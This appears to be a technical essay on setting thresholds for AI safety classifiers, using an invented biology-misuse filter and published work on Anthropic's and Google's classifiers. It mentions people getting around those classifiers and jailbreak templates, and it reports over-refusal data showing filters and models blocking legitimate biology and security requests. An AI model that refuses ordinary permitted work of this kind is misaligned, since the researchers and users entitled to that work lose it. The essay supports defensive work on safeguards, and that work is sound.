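# Setting thresholds for AI safety classifiers when hard benign test cases are scarce

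## What a safety classifier's threshold does, and why hard benign cases are scarce

A safety classifier is a model that reads a request to an AI system, the system's reply, or the whole exchange, and scores it for harmfulness. AI companies run these classifiers, also called filters, alongside their chatbots to catch people who want help with, say, a biological weapon or a cyberattack. The operator chooses a threshold, and the filter flags every case that scores above it. The system may then refuse, send the exchange to a human reviewer, or pass it to a second, more careful filter. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe a system at the AI company Anthropic in which a first filter that uses little compute sent about 5.5% of live traffic on for a second check. The two stages together would have refused 0.05% of live traffic.

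Benign requests are most likely to trip a filter when they look like attacks, and operators have few realistic examples of such requests to test a threshold on.

### Scores, thresholds and the two errors

A *negative* is a benign case, which the filter should leave alone, and a *positive* is a harmful case, which it should flag. The *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of negatives that the filter flags, and the *detection rate*, or true positive rate, is the share of positives that it flags. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026), a study of filters that read a language model's internal activations, uses the same definitions but calls the FPR the "false-block rate".

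Some papers instead call whichever class is scarce the positive one, so if benign look-alikes are scarce, a wrongly blocked researcher counts as a false negative. Swapping the labels doesn't change the mathematics. Usage can also be inconsistent within a single paper. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), who built a cyber-misuse filter for Google's models, justify part of their method by saying that "true negatives are very rare", where they apparently mean attacks.

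Raising the threshold removes flags from harmful and benign cases alike, so the FPR and the detection rate fall together, and lowering it raises both. An operator can avoid this tradeoff only if every harmful case scores higher than every benign one. Scoring each harmful request above its harmless near-twin is not enough. Suppose, with invented scores, that a harmful request gets 5 and its near-twin gets 4, while in another such pair the scores are 2 and 1. The classifier has ranked both pairs correctly, but any threshold low enough to catch the second harmful request also flags the first harmless one.

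For the same reason, a classifier's ranking score is a poor guide to setting its threshold. The usual ranking measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case outscores a randomly chosen benign one. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors for jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into answering what it would otherwise refuse). Some detectors with a high AUROC caught few attacks of a particular family at a low FPR.

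Operators typically start by choosing an FPR budget, the highest FPR they will accept. They then score a *calibration set* of labelled benign cases and set the threshold at the score that only the budgeted share exceeds. For a budget α, that is the (1 − α) quantile of the calibration scores. One of Tehabsim and colleagues' calibration sets held 200 benign prompts, so a 1% budget allowed at most two flags.

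The budget then holds for that kind of prompt and may not hold for any other, so an FPR can be interpreted only alongside the set of negatives used to measure it. One detector guarding Llama-2 had its threshold set to flag 5% of Dolly, a collection of curated instructions. At that threshold, it flagged 23.6% of the prompts in ToxicChat, which were written by real users.

That matters because some negatives are much harder than others. A *hard negative* resembles a harmful case in topic or wording. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, contrast "How do I shoot someone?" with "Where can I shoot a good photo?", and the photography question is among the easiest hard negatives. Kramár and colleagues give a more realistic example, a question about how the 2017 Equifax breach exploited a flaw in the Apache Struts software. An *adversarial negative* is a harmless request that takes the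 form of an attack. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes such requests as wrapped in role-play preambles, hypothetical framings or persona instructions. At a single threshold, the filter that Kramár and colleagues selected flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts, 6.7% of short hard negatives, and 11.5% of synthetic conversations that imitate a gradual attack but never turn malicious.

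### An invented running example

An invented filter for biology misuse runs on a service that handles 1,000,000 benign exchanges a day. Nearly all are everyday exchanges about things like recipes and emails. One in a hundred is on-topic, such as a biology student's homework. A few are hard, such as a vaccine researcher's question about growing a virus, and a very few are adversarial, meaning harmless biology questions inside a jailbreak template. Each group of negatives (benign exchanges) of similar difficulty is a *stratum*. The operator has labelled some cases from each stratum and counted how many the filter flags at two candidate thresholds, 2 and 3, on a scale where higher scores are more suspect.

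| Stratum (invented) | Share of benign traffic | Exchanges a day | Labelled cases | Flagged at threshold 2 | Flagged at threshold 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday | 98.9% | 989,000 | 20,000 | 4 (0.02%) | 1 (0.005%) |
| On-topic | 1% | 10,000 | 2,000 | 20 (1%) | 6 (0.3%) |
| Hard | 0.09% | 900 | 200 | 24 (12%) | 10 (5%) |
| Adversarial | 0.01% | 100 | 12 | 5 (42%) | 3 (25%) |

To get an overall FPR, the operator multiplies each stratum's rate by its daily traffic, adds the results, and divides by total traffic. Threshold 2 produces roughly 448 false positives a day: about 198 everyday, 100 on-topic, 108 hard and 42 adversarial. Out of a million exchanges, that is an FPR near 0.045%, close to the refusal rate that Cunningham and colleagues measured on real traffic. This overall rate looks excellent even though the filter blocks 5 of the 12 adversarial negatives at the same threshold,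 though 12 cases give only a rough estimate of the adversarial rate.

The two hardest strata make up 0.1% of benign traffic but produce a third of the false flags. At threshold 3, false flags fall to about 149 a day, an FPR of 0.015%, and nearly half of them come from those two strata. A stricter limit on the overall FPR therefore concentrates the remaining errors on people with unusual but legitimate requests.

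Two filters with the same overall flag rate can also differ a good deal on hard benign cases. Cunningham and colleagues tuned several filters to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. But one filter, a low-compute probe that reads the main model's activations, flagged benign scientific requests more often than the others did.

### Why most flags are false

The invented filter detects 90% of test attacks at threshold 2 and 78% at threshold 3. Now add 20 real attacks a day to the million benign exchanges, and assume that they are as easy to detect as the test attacks. At threshold 2 the filter catches 18 of them. Those 18 sit among 448 false flags, so only about 4% of flags are true. This share is the filter's *precision*:

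precision = (attacks × detection rate) / (attacks × detection rate + benign cases × FPR)

The benign cases outnumber the attacks 50,000 to one, so even a tiny FPR across a million benign cases produces far more flags than a high detection rate across 20 attacks. Tehabsim and colleagues make the general point that modest FPRs become a problem when most inputs are benign. For half of the flags to be true at the same detection rate, the invented filter's FPR would have to fall to 0.0018%, about 25 times lower than it is.

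Threshold 3 raises precision to about 9%. Each day, it flags roughly 298 fewer benign exchanges and misses 2.4 more attacks, or about 125 fewer false flags per extra missed attack. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed attack does, which error rates don't measure.

Precision also depends on how often the service is attacked, which the operator does not control and may not know. If 200 people a day attacked the service, the same filter at threshold 2 would have a precision of about 29%. Even a precision of 4% can be useful when flagged exchanges go to a second filter or a human reviewer, because one in 26 of them is an attack, compared with one in 50,000 before filtering. But if the service refuses every flagged request, it refuses about 25 legitimate requests for each attack it stops.

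### Why hard negatives are scarce

Random sampling finds very few hard negatives. Anthropic tested an earlier filter on 5,000 conversations drawn at random from ordinary users' traffic (*Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025). A sample of that size from the invented service would contain four or five hard negatives and, more likely than not, no adversarial ones. Collecting just the 12 adversarial cases this way would require reading about 120,000 exchanges, and collecting 200 would require reading about two million.

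Someone must also decide whether each candidate is benign, and in the domains that matter most, that takes an expert. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two examples. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and the scientists behind the blood-pressure drug captopril began by isolating toxic components of snake venom. Kramár and colleagues relied on cybersecurity experts to curate and label their short hard negatives.

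Test sets written by experts are small. *Evaluating calibrated refusal and safe usefulness in dual-use biology settings* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) introduced BioSecBench-Refusal, a benchmark with 61 legitimate research tasks and 46 disguised threats. Fourteen specialists wrote those 107 items, according to LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes another biology test set with 144 benign prompts, which include both plain biology and cases close to the boundary.

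Experts also disagree about whether particular work is harmful. In September 2026 Anthropic reported five cases in which researchers had used its Claude models for potentially harmful work on pathogens and toxins. The company did not claim that the researchers meant to build weapons, but said that all of them had tried to get around its restrictions. The virologist Kristian Andersen objected that many of the experiments, if not all, were basic biology, the Greek news site Dnews reported in *Μπορεί η AI να βοηθήσει στη δημιουργία βιολογικών όπλων;*. A user can also split a dangerous project into dozens of innocent-looking tasks, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*. A labeller who sees only one exchange may have no way to label it correctly.

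Many of the best candidates for hard benign test cases are unavailable because of privacy. Under the zero-retention agreements that Anthropic offers some business customers, the company keeps the safety classifier's results but not the inputs or outputs, with exceptions for legal duties and misuse, so it can count the flags on such an account but cannot read what triggered them. A newer arrangement, announced in Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, puts the stored data in cloud infrastructure that the customer controls. Anthropic developed it with customers in healthcare and manufacturing, among other industries. Legitimate requests that resemble misuse are probably more common in those industries than among the general public.

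Developers start with almost no hard benign cases in a new domain. When Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it deliberately blocked almost all biology queries, then spent weeks refining which ones to block, using expert advice and new training data. New attacks create a similar shortage. Researchers at Amazon found a way around the same model's cybersecurity filter, and within three weeks Anthropic had trained a replacement that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that the replacement also flags benign coding and debugging requests more often. A developer can quickly generate examples of a known attack, but has to wait for harmless requests that share its form to appear in traffic.

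Developers can write hard negatives themselves or have a model generate them, and Kramár and colleagues did so for their multi-turn conversations. Such cases are easy to produce, but a filter may not score them as it would score real ones.

### Who bears the errors

At threshold 2, a person who sends the invented service ten everyday requests has about a 0.2% chance of being flagged at least once. For a biologist who sends ten hard benign requests, the chance is about 72%, if the flags are independent. The overall FPR of 0.045% describes the service fairly but greatly understates how often that biologist is flagged.

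Real complaints come from the same sort of people. After the release of Fable 5, Valentina Palmiotti, who heads offensive security research at IBM's X-Force unit, wrote that it "rejects any request that could be tangentially cyber related", according to SC Media. The security veteran Matt Suiche reported that even a request to "write secure code" set off the safeguards. These anecdotes don't show how often benign requests are blocked, but Anthropic says it sets the filter to catch some requests that it believes are probably benign, as a safety margin, so that fewer harmful ones get through.

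An operator may block some legitimate professionals on purpose, and by its definition those blocks are not false positives. Anthropic, for example, classes penetration testing and exploit development as high-risk uses. It accepts that they are part of security professionals' daily work, but intends to block them until it can restrict access to people it knows to be legitimate. A filter that blocks a harmless tester with a client's written permission is therefore working as intended. Before anyone can compute an FPR, the operator has to decide whether such a case counts as a negative.

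Biologists are in much the same position. An update in August 2026 cut the number of biology requests that Fable 5 handed to a less capable model by about 85%, which mainly helped students, clinicians and people with health questions. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked, and Anthropic advised on a help page against using the model for professional biology research. Other companies' models have this problem too. LatchBio reports that refusal rates across the models tested on BioSecBench-Refusal ranged from 7% to 74% on the legitimate tasks and from 1% to 62% on the disguised threats, though these figures may include refusals by the models themselves as well as by filters.

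## Deciding which errors the threshold must limit

The invented filter could use threshold 2, with about 448 false flags and 2 missed attacks a day, or threshold 3, with about 149 false flags and 4.4 missed attacks. To choose, the operator needs an aim precise enough to compute with, because different aims lead to different thresholds even when the error rates are the same. The operator could limit the FPR on all traffic, assign a harm value to each error, minimise a weighted sum of error rates, or cap the FPR in each stratum separately.

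### A budget for all traffic

An overall FPR budget α leads to a simple rule:

choose the threshold with the highest detection rate for which FPR on all benign traffic ≤ α

That is the lowest threshold that stays within α. At α = 0.1%, the invented service can raise up to 1,000 false flags a day. Thresholds 2 and 3 both stay well below that limit. The operator would prefer threshold 2 because it catches more attacks, and could set an even lower one.

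The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, supports this aim. A text's likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the text is among harmful cases than among benign ones. The lemma shows that flagging the texts with the highest ratios gives the highest detection rate of any rule with the same FPR. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter built on this principle. Its model estimates how probable a text is if it is unsafe and if it is safe, then scores the text by the difference between the logarithms of the two estimates. The lemma's guarantee applies to the true probabilities, which the model only approximates. The guarantee also assumes a fixed population of attacks, but attackers adapt.

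The operator doesn't need to know how common attacks are, which Lek and colleagues say is often unknown in practice. But the operator must choose α, because the mathematics doesn't determine it. *Gate AI* (2026), an evaluation of a security filter for language models, uses 1%. Operators report that above roughly that rate, users tire of false alarms and start to ignore or bypass the detector. On the invented service, a 1% limit would allow 10,000 false flags a day, compared with 20 attacks.

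The main weakness of an overall budget is that it doesn't account for who gets flagged. A filter that flagged all 1,000 of the invented service's hard and adversarial exchanges, and nothing else, would meet a 0.1% budget exactly. A change in the benign traffic can also push the false positive rate at a fixed threshold over budget, as happened with the Llama-2 detector that Tehabsim and colleagues tested.

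### A price on each error

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives a threshold from the costs of the two errors. Suppose that a false positive costs c_FP, a missed attack costs c_FN, and correct decisions cost nothing. If an exchange has probability p of being harmful, flagging it costs (1 − p) × c_FP on average, and letting it through costs p × c_FN. Flagging is cheaper when

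p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

If a missed attack is as bad as 99 false flags, the cutoff is a 1% probability of attack, so the operator should flag many requests that are almost certainly harmless. Elkan compares this to a bank sensibly declining a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

On the invented service, 298 benign exchanges and 2.4 attacks a day score between 2 and 3, so about 0.8% of the exchanges in that band are harmful. That is below the 1% cutoff, so the filter should not flag them, and threshold 3 is the better choice. If a missed attack were as bad as 1,000 false flags, the cutoff would be about 0.1% and threshold 2 would be better. The two thresholds are equally good when a missed attack is as bad as about 125 false flags.

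The answer also depends on how common attacks are. With 200 attacks a day instead of 20, about 7% of the exchanges in the band would be harmful, and threshold 2 would win even at a cost ratio of 99. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, shows how much this matters when choosing between models. Hu tested language models as content moderators and compared them by expected cost:

cost = (1 − π) × FPR + π × λ × miss rate

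Here π is the share of content that is harmful, and λ is how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. The model OLMo-2-7B missed 54% of harmful items but rarely flagged benign ones, and it was the preferred moderator when π was at most 5%. Raising λ to 10 favoured models that missed fewer harmful items. At one attack per 50,000 benign exchanges, Hu's error rates imply that λ would have to be about 9,700 before the generally stronger Qwen2.5-32B became preferable to OLMo.

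The hardest requirement for a safety filter to meet is that its score be a trustworthy probability. A score is *calibrated* if a share p of the cases that score p are harmful. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) restates the cost rule for calibrated models, under which the best threshold is the cost of a false positive divided by the combined cost of a false positive and a false negative. But all six general-purpose models in Hu's main comparison were overconfident. Hu corrected them by converting each probability p to the logit scale, ln(p/(1 − p)), and dividing by a constant fitted to labelled data. This cut the average calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6. The worst model needed a constant of 9, which turns a score of 99% into about 62%.

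Hu's test data were half harmful, so even corrected probabilities would be far too high for real traffic. Elkan gives a formula for moving to a new base rate, which is easiest to use with odds:

new odds = old odds × (new odds of harm in traffic / old odds of harm in the test data)

A score of 99% on balanced data means odds of 99 to 1. On the invented service, where the odds of an attack are 1 to 50,000, the same score means a 0.2% probability of an attack. To reach the 1% cutoff, an exchange would need a balanced-data score of about 99.8%. With ten times as many attacks, 98.1% would be enough. The formula assumes that the proportion of attacks changes but the kinds of benign and harmful cases stay the same.

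So the rule depends on accuracy at the extreme end of the scale. The usual calibration measure, expected calibration error, is little help there because it averages the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy across the whole scale. Lek and colleagues report 0.0875 for their filter against 0.1384 for Qwen3Guard, a competitor. This is a clear improvement, but an average gap of nearly nine percentage points doesn't show whether 99.8% can be trusted. *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) also proves that expected calibration error is not aligned with decisions based on how bad each error is, so a better value need not mean better decisions. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) analyses a further problem, which is that even a perfectly calibrated classifier can give the same score to cases with very different true probabilities, such as a vaccine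 researcher and an attacker.

The costs can also be set incorrectly. Elkan gives the example of a public bank loan dataset that assigns a cost of 5 to lending to someone who defaults, 1 to refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 to correct decisions. But a refusal leaves the bank with the same amount of cash whether or not the applicant would have repaid, so both kinds of refusal should have the same cost. The operator of a filter could make a similar mistake by counting the cost of human review only for benign flags. If each review costs r, the operator pays it for harmful and benign flags alike, and the cutoff becomes (c_FP + r)/(c_FP + c_FN).

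Few operators could defend a single figure for the harm of a missed attack. Flores and colleagues suggest instead comparing classifiers over a plausible range of ratios between the harm of a missed attack and that of a false alarm. An operator who skips this step and chooses the threshold with the highest accuracy still assumes a ratio, because accuracy treats both errors as equally harmful.

### A weighted sum of error rates

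An operator can also measure the error rate on each set of test cases, give each rate a weight, and choose the threshold with the lowest weighted average:

loss = (w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

Each e is a false positive rate on a benign set or a miss rate on a set of attacks. This aim doesn't require calibrated probabilities, and it can weight hard negatives separately. It works even when the mix of test cases differs from the mix in real traffic.

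The weights are easy to misread, however. *Parametric ROC Analysis and Optimal Cutoff Selection* (2026), a paper on medical test cutoffs, gives the expected loss from a type of error as the loss per error times the prevalence of the class times the error rate. A weight on an error rate therefore combines the loss per error with the prevalence, and a small weight on a rare group can imply a large loss per error. For its Gemini filter, Google DeepMind used weights of 50 for ordinary benign traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for hard negatives. If the invented service used these weights, and applied the weight of 2 to its hard and adversarial strata separately, it would be treating one hard false positive as being as bad as about 44 ordinary ones, one adversarial false positive as bad as about 400, and one missed attack as bad as about 5,000.

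With these weights, the loss is slightly lower at threshold 2 (2.69%) than at threshold 3 (2.89%). But the error rate on the adversarial stratum contributes more to the loss at threshold 2 than any other error rate, and it is based on 12 cases. If threshold 3 had flagged two of those cases instead of three, it would have had the lower loss. A weighted sum also lets a good result on one set offset a bad result on another, so it doesn't guarantee a limit on the error rate for any particular group.

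### A cap for each stratum

Separate caps do give each group a guarantee, provided that the operator can measure its FPR:

choose the lowest threshold for which FPR in stratum s ≤ α_s, for every stratum s

With a 10% cap on the hard stratum, threshold 2 fails because it flags 12% of hard negatives, while threshold 3 passes because it flags 5%. Neither meets the same cap on the adversarial stratum, where they flag 42% and 25%. Setting these caps doesn't require an estimate of how common attacks are. A threshold that meets them will still do so when the mix of strata changes, as long as the cases within each stratum stay the same.

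The drawback is that the hardest stratum determines the threshold for every stratum. To meet the adversarial cap, the operator would have to go above threshold 3, and the filter would catch fewer than 78% of attacks to avoid blocking some of the 100 adversarial negatives a day. If the filter reacts mainly to the jailbreak template, a threshold that lets through harmless questions in the template will also let through harmful ones. In that case the operator needs a better filter or a looser cap.

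Caps also require labelled cases in every stratum. With 12 adversarial negatives, a 10% cap allows one flag in the sample, but 12 cases are too few to show that the cap holds in real traffic. With larger samples, a rank-based method can set thresholds with a stated guarantee.

Separate thresholds for different groups might avoid the conflict. *Gate AI* uses one threshold throughout but also computes the threshold at which each data source would have the same FPR. If these thresholds differ widely, the common threshold suits some sources badly. A live filter could apply separate thresholds only if it could identify each request's group, and attackers would try to make their requests look like they came from the group with the most lenient threshold.

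| Aim (invented service) | Threshold 2 | Threshold 3 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall FPR of at most 0.1% | 0.045% | 0.015% | 2, because both pass and it catches more |
| Lowest daily cost, one missed attack = 99 false flags | 646 | 585 | 3 |
| Lowest weighted sum, weights 50, 5 and 2 | 2.69% | 2.89% | 2 |
| Hard-stratum FPR of at most 10% | 12% | 5% | 3 |
| Adversarial-stratum FPR of at most 10% | 42% | 25% | Neither |

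An operator can combine aims, for example by adding a cap on the hard stratum to an overall budget. With these figures, the combination leads to threshold 3, which misses 2.4 more attacks a day.

### Anthropic's budget

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++ (January 2026) comes closest to setting an overall budget. Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They set most refusal thresholds so that a filter would refuse 0.1% of WildChat. With that rate fixed, they could compare filters by how many attacks each one stopped.

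They treated the first stage of their two-stage system differently. Because it refuses nothing itself and only passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger filter, they set its threshold to flag the vast majority of attacks from internal red-teaming, in which testers try to break the system. They targeted a detection rate and accepted the resulting FPR, and about 10% of traffic went on to the second stage.

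| System | How the team set the threshold | Production traffic refused | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 red-team queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 0.1% of WildChat | 0.073% | 0.01871 |
| One filter reading the whole exchange | 0.1% of WildChat | 0.038% | 0.00885 |
| Two-stage cascade | First stage from red-team attacks, second at 0.1% of WildChat | 0.036% | 0.00878 |
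| Final system, with a probe as first stage | Not stated | 0.050% | 0.00505 |

The top two systems had the same WildChat budget, yet one refused nearly twice as much production traffic as the other. Part of the gap may come from differences in traffic, since the filters guarded different Claude models. Either way, a budget set on a public dataset only roughly predicted the refusal rate in production.

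The final system's 0.05% comes from a shadow test that Cunningham and colleagues ran from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. In a shadow test, a filter scores live traffic without acting on it. The figure counts every flag, including any on real attacks, so the share of traffic wrongly flagged is at most 0.05%. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries and reports an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. The drop is only about a third when compared with the more recent version of the original design in the table, and the final system refuses slightly more than the two systems in between. It is more robust than those two and needs much less computation.

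None of these thresholds limits errors on hard benign cases. Cunningham and colleagues' probe flagged some benign science requests too readily, but they did not report how often. An operator following this approach could stay within budget without knowing how often it blocks benign requests from biologists.

### Google DeepMind's weights

In a paper also published in January 2026, Kramár and colleagues used a weighted sum of errors to select probes for Google's Gemini models. They trained each probe design from 100 random starting points, then chose the version and threshold with the lowest weighted error on validation data. They gave flags on ordinary prompts a weight of 50 because they thought such prompts should almost never trigger the filter. They considered an occasional flag on a hard negative acceptable and gave it a weight of 2.

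But the validation data held no hard negatives, so choosing the threshold meant balancing false flags on ordinary prompts against missed attacks. The weight of 2 affected only the final test score. According to the appendix, the validation set had 8,283 short ordinary prompts, none about coding. The 33,132 ordinary prompts in the test set were all about coding, a deliberate change to see whether the threshold would still work.

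The team first gave missed attacks a weight of 1. They raised it to 5 because the probes missed too many attacks, and published both sets of results. For the probe design that they selected, the error rates were:

| Test set | Missed attacks weighted 1 | Missed attacks weighted 5 (final) |
|---|---|---|
| Short ordinary prompts flagged | 0.21% | 0.7% |
| Very long ordinary prompts flagged | 0.37% | 1.23% |
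| Short hard negatives flagged | 2.01% | 6.71% |
| Multi-turn hard negatives flagged | 1.64% | 11.48% |
| Short attacks missed | 16.71% | 8.58% |
| Multi-turn attacks missed | 39.38% | 26.25% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 7.67% | 2.41% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 69.61% | 42.46% |

The weight on hard negatives was 2 in both columns, yet the share flagged more than tripled for short ones and rose sevenfold for multi-turn ones. The weight on missed attacks effectively determined how often the filter would block harmless security questions, though some of the change may come from selecting a different training run.

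The hard-negative rates are also rough. The appendix lists 812 very long ordinary prompts and 17,108 jailbreak prompts but doesn't list the number of hard negatives. The published percentages are consistent with 149 short and 61 multi-turn hard negatives. If those counts are right, the final probe flagged 10 of the short cases and 7 of the multi-turn cases, and one more flagged conversation would raise the multi-turn rate by 1.6 points.

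On the invented service, leaving out the hard cases can reverse the decision. With missed attacks weighted 1, threshold 3 scores best on the full weighted sum. Without the hard and adversarial strata, threshold 2 scores best under the same weights, because the sum then omits most of the extra harm that threshold 2 does to legitimate biologists.

Kramár and colleagues also tried hard cutoffs for FPRs, which work like caps, but dropped them because the score jumped confusingly whenever a classifier crossed a cutoff. Earlier in the project, they searched for new probe designs with AlphaEvolve, a Google system that repeatedly has a language model rewrite programs and keeps the best. The search minimised the largest of several weighted error rates. The weights were 200 for false positives on ordinary prompts, 40 for those on long prompts, 6.7 for those on benign cyber prompts and 4 for missed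 attacks. Keeping the largest weighted rate below 1 would mean keeping the error rates below 0.5%, 2.5%, about 15% and 25% respectively. This acts like a set of proportional caps, but the score changes without sudden jumps, and a low error rate on ordinary prompts can't make up for a high one on cyber prompts.

### What a false positive costs in a cascade

In a cascade, a second filter checks whatever the first one flags. A false positive at the first stage uses some computing and perhaps adds a short delay, and the user may never notice. A miss at the first stage is final, because the second filter never checks the case. The operator should therefore set the first threshold much lower than for a filter that refuses requests directly.

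*Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025) works out the costs for a medical classifier that can refer patients to a human. If a review costs c_R and never errs, the three options for a case with probability p of being harmful cost

pass: p × c_FN  review: c_R  refuse: (1 − p) × c_FP

If p is the probability that an exchange is harmful, review is better than passing it when p > c_R/c_FN, and refusing outright is better than review only when p > 1 − c_R/c_FP. Suppose the losses on the invented service are c_FP = 1 for a false refusal, c_FN = 99 for a missed attack and c_R = 0.01 for a review. The operator should then review exchanges with between about a 0.01% and a 99% chance of being harmful, and refuse outright only those above 99%. Without review, it would refuse everything above 1%.

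In Anthropic's final system, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the second stage cleared about 109 of every 110 escalated exchanges. Refusing everything the probe escalated would have made the service unusable, but using the probe as a first stage helped cut computation to about an eighth of what the earlier cascade needed.

In the Gemini cascade, Kramár and colleagues accept their probe's decision when its score is very low or very high and send only the cases in between to a language model. The language model therefore never checks a benign request with an extreme score. The cascade sent less than 10% of cases to the language model and had a lower weighted error than either classifier alone, although the error bars are wide.

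Real second stages also make mistakes, and both stages may wrongly flag the same hard negatives. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model that the team used as a second stage, flagged 14.09% of short hard negatives and 19.67% of multi-turn ones when it judged every case alone. Both rates are well above the selected probe's, so escalation may not help users who send such requests, even if it lowers the combined error. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe's scores agreed less with an external filter's than two external filters' scores agreed with each other, which is a reason to pair a probe with an external filter. But they measured this on jailbreak attempts, so it doesn't show whether the probe and filter make the same mistakes on benign requests.

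Suppose the invented service adds a second filter that clears 95% of the false flags from the everyday and on-topic strata but only half of those from the hard and adversarial ones. At threshold 2, wrongful refusals fall from 448 a day to about 90. The two hardest strata account for about 75 of those 90, whereas they accounted for a third of the total before. The service now wrongly refuses 6% of hard negatives, which meets the 10% cap on that stratum, but it still wrongly refuses about 21% of adversarial ones.

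## Sorting benign cases by difficulty and finding more hard ones

Every error rate for the invented service depends on how the operator sorted its exchanges into strata. If some vaccine researchers' questions moved from the hard stratum to the on-topic one, the false positive rates for both strata would change even though the filter had not. The operator therefore needs a sorting rule that works on both new and already labelled cases.

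*Dissecting Sample Hardness* (Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar, 2024) divides hard cases into mislabelled cases, cases from outside the data a model learned from, and atypical cases, which are rare but valid. For a safety filter, an attack labelled benign is mislabelled, while a researcher's unusual question about growing a virus is atypical. The operator wants many more of the atypical cases and none of the mislabelled ones. Seedat and colleagues tested 13 measures of difficulty, mostly on images. Measures that track a model's confidence during training did best overall, but how well each measure worked depended on the kind of hardness. None of the measures can show which kind a dataset contains.

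### Ways to define difficulty

Experts in the field can rate how close a benign request comes to harmful content. They need a written scale, and each case needs at least two ratings to check agreement. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) found that hired workers labelled prompts less accurately than a panel of three language models, and attributed the gap to the workers' lack of expertise. Expert ratings don't depend on any model's quirks, but for that reason they can miss what causes a filter to flag a benign request. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) includes questions that any reader would recognise as safe, such as how to kill someone in the video game Call of Duty. Meta's Llama 2 chat model, with its original instructions, flatly refused 24 of the 25 questions of that type.

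Cases can also be sorted by how they are built, such as whether they contain a trigger word like "kill", sit inside an attack template, or run over many turns. This needs only a clear rule that anyone can reapply. But a construction that is hard for one model may be easy for another. Llama 2 flatly refused 96% of the questions set in a safe context such as a video game and 44% of the privacy questions about fictional characters, while GPT-4 flatly refused 0% and 52%. Even within one filter design, multi-turn hard negatives were easier than short ones for one version of the Gemini filter and harder for the final version.

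Another approach is to show each benign case to several other models and count the refusals. Cui and colleagues built a hard subset this way, from about 1,000 prompts that their panel judged safe but at least three of the largest or newest models rejected. The count reflects those models' policies at the time, so it can go out of date. It is useful for a new filter only if the cases that are hard for those models are also hard for the filter.

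Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, provide weak evidence that different safeguards tend to fail on the same benign prompts. They put seven safeguards around the language model Vicuna-7B, one at a time, and tested each on the same 100 benign prompts. At least one safeguard led to a refusal on 60 of the prompts, compared with the 81 expected if the refusals were independent. This gap suggests that the safeguards' failures overlap, but much of it may come from Vicuna itself, which refuses 8 of the prompts with no safeguard. If all seven setups inherit those refusals, the expected number falls to about 68.

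Running one model repeatedly on the same case shows how close the case lies to that model's decision boundary. This works only if the answers can vary, so the operator needs to either sample from a model that writes out its verdicts or train several copies of a filter from different starting points. In *Safety Through Reasoning*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) ran a guard model (a language model trained to act as a safety classifier) four times on each training case. The model was right all four times on 85% of the cases. The researchers treated a case as difficult if the model got it right two or three times.

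A few runs sort cases only roughly. If a model gets a case right 80% of the time, it has a 51% chance of getting it right three times in a row, so three runs would make about half of such cases look easy. More runs help only up to a point. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* scored attack prompts by how often 64 runs of Llama-3-8B produced a harmful answer, but 2,607 of the 5,000 prompts never produced one, so the score could not rank those prompts against each other.

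Consistent errors are hard to interpret too. In *DT-Guard*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) treat a case that their model gets wrong in all three runs as a gap in its abilities, and train harder on it. To separate difficult cases from wrong labels, Sreedhar and colleagues counted a case as difficult only if it had at least two correct answers. Somebody has to read the case to find out whether the model or the label is wrong.

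### Why the filter's own score can't define the strata

Sorting benign cases by the score that the filter under test gives them is circular, though it would be the easiest method. Suppose the operator of the invented service calls a benign exchange "hard" whenever it scores above 2. At threshold 2, the FPR is then 100% on hard cases and zero on the rest, however good or bad the filter is. The strata would also change each time developers retrained the filter.

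Choosing test cases because an earlier version of the filter flagged them causes a milder form of the same problem. Some of those cases scored high partly by chance, so a retrained version will probably flag fewer of them even if it is no better overall. Similarly, models used to select a test set can look worse on it than other models do. Llama-2-70b refused slightly fewer prompts than the smaller Llama-2 models on the full OR-Bench set but more on the hard subset, and Cui and colleagues suggest this may be due to how they built the subset.

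Even an independent measure of difficulty may only rank the cases. The invented strata are ranked from 1 to 4, but the steps between them are unequal. At threshold 2, the odds of a flag rise about 50-fold from everyday to on-topic cases, 14-fold from on-topic to hard, and 5-fold from hard to adversarial (3.9, 2.6 and 1.7 on the logit scale). The ranks alone don't show these distances, or how far beyond the adversarial stratum a still harder one would lie, so they aren't enough to predict an FPR from difficulty.

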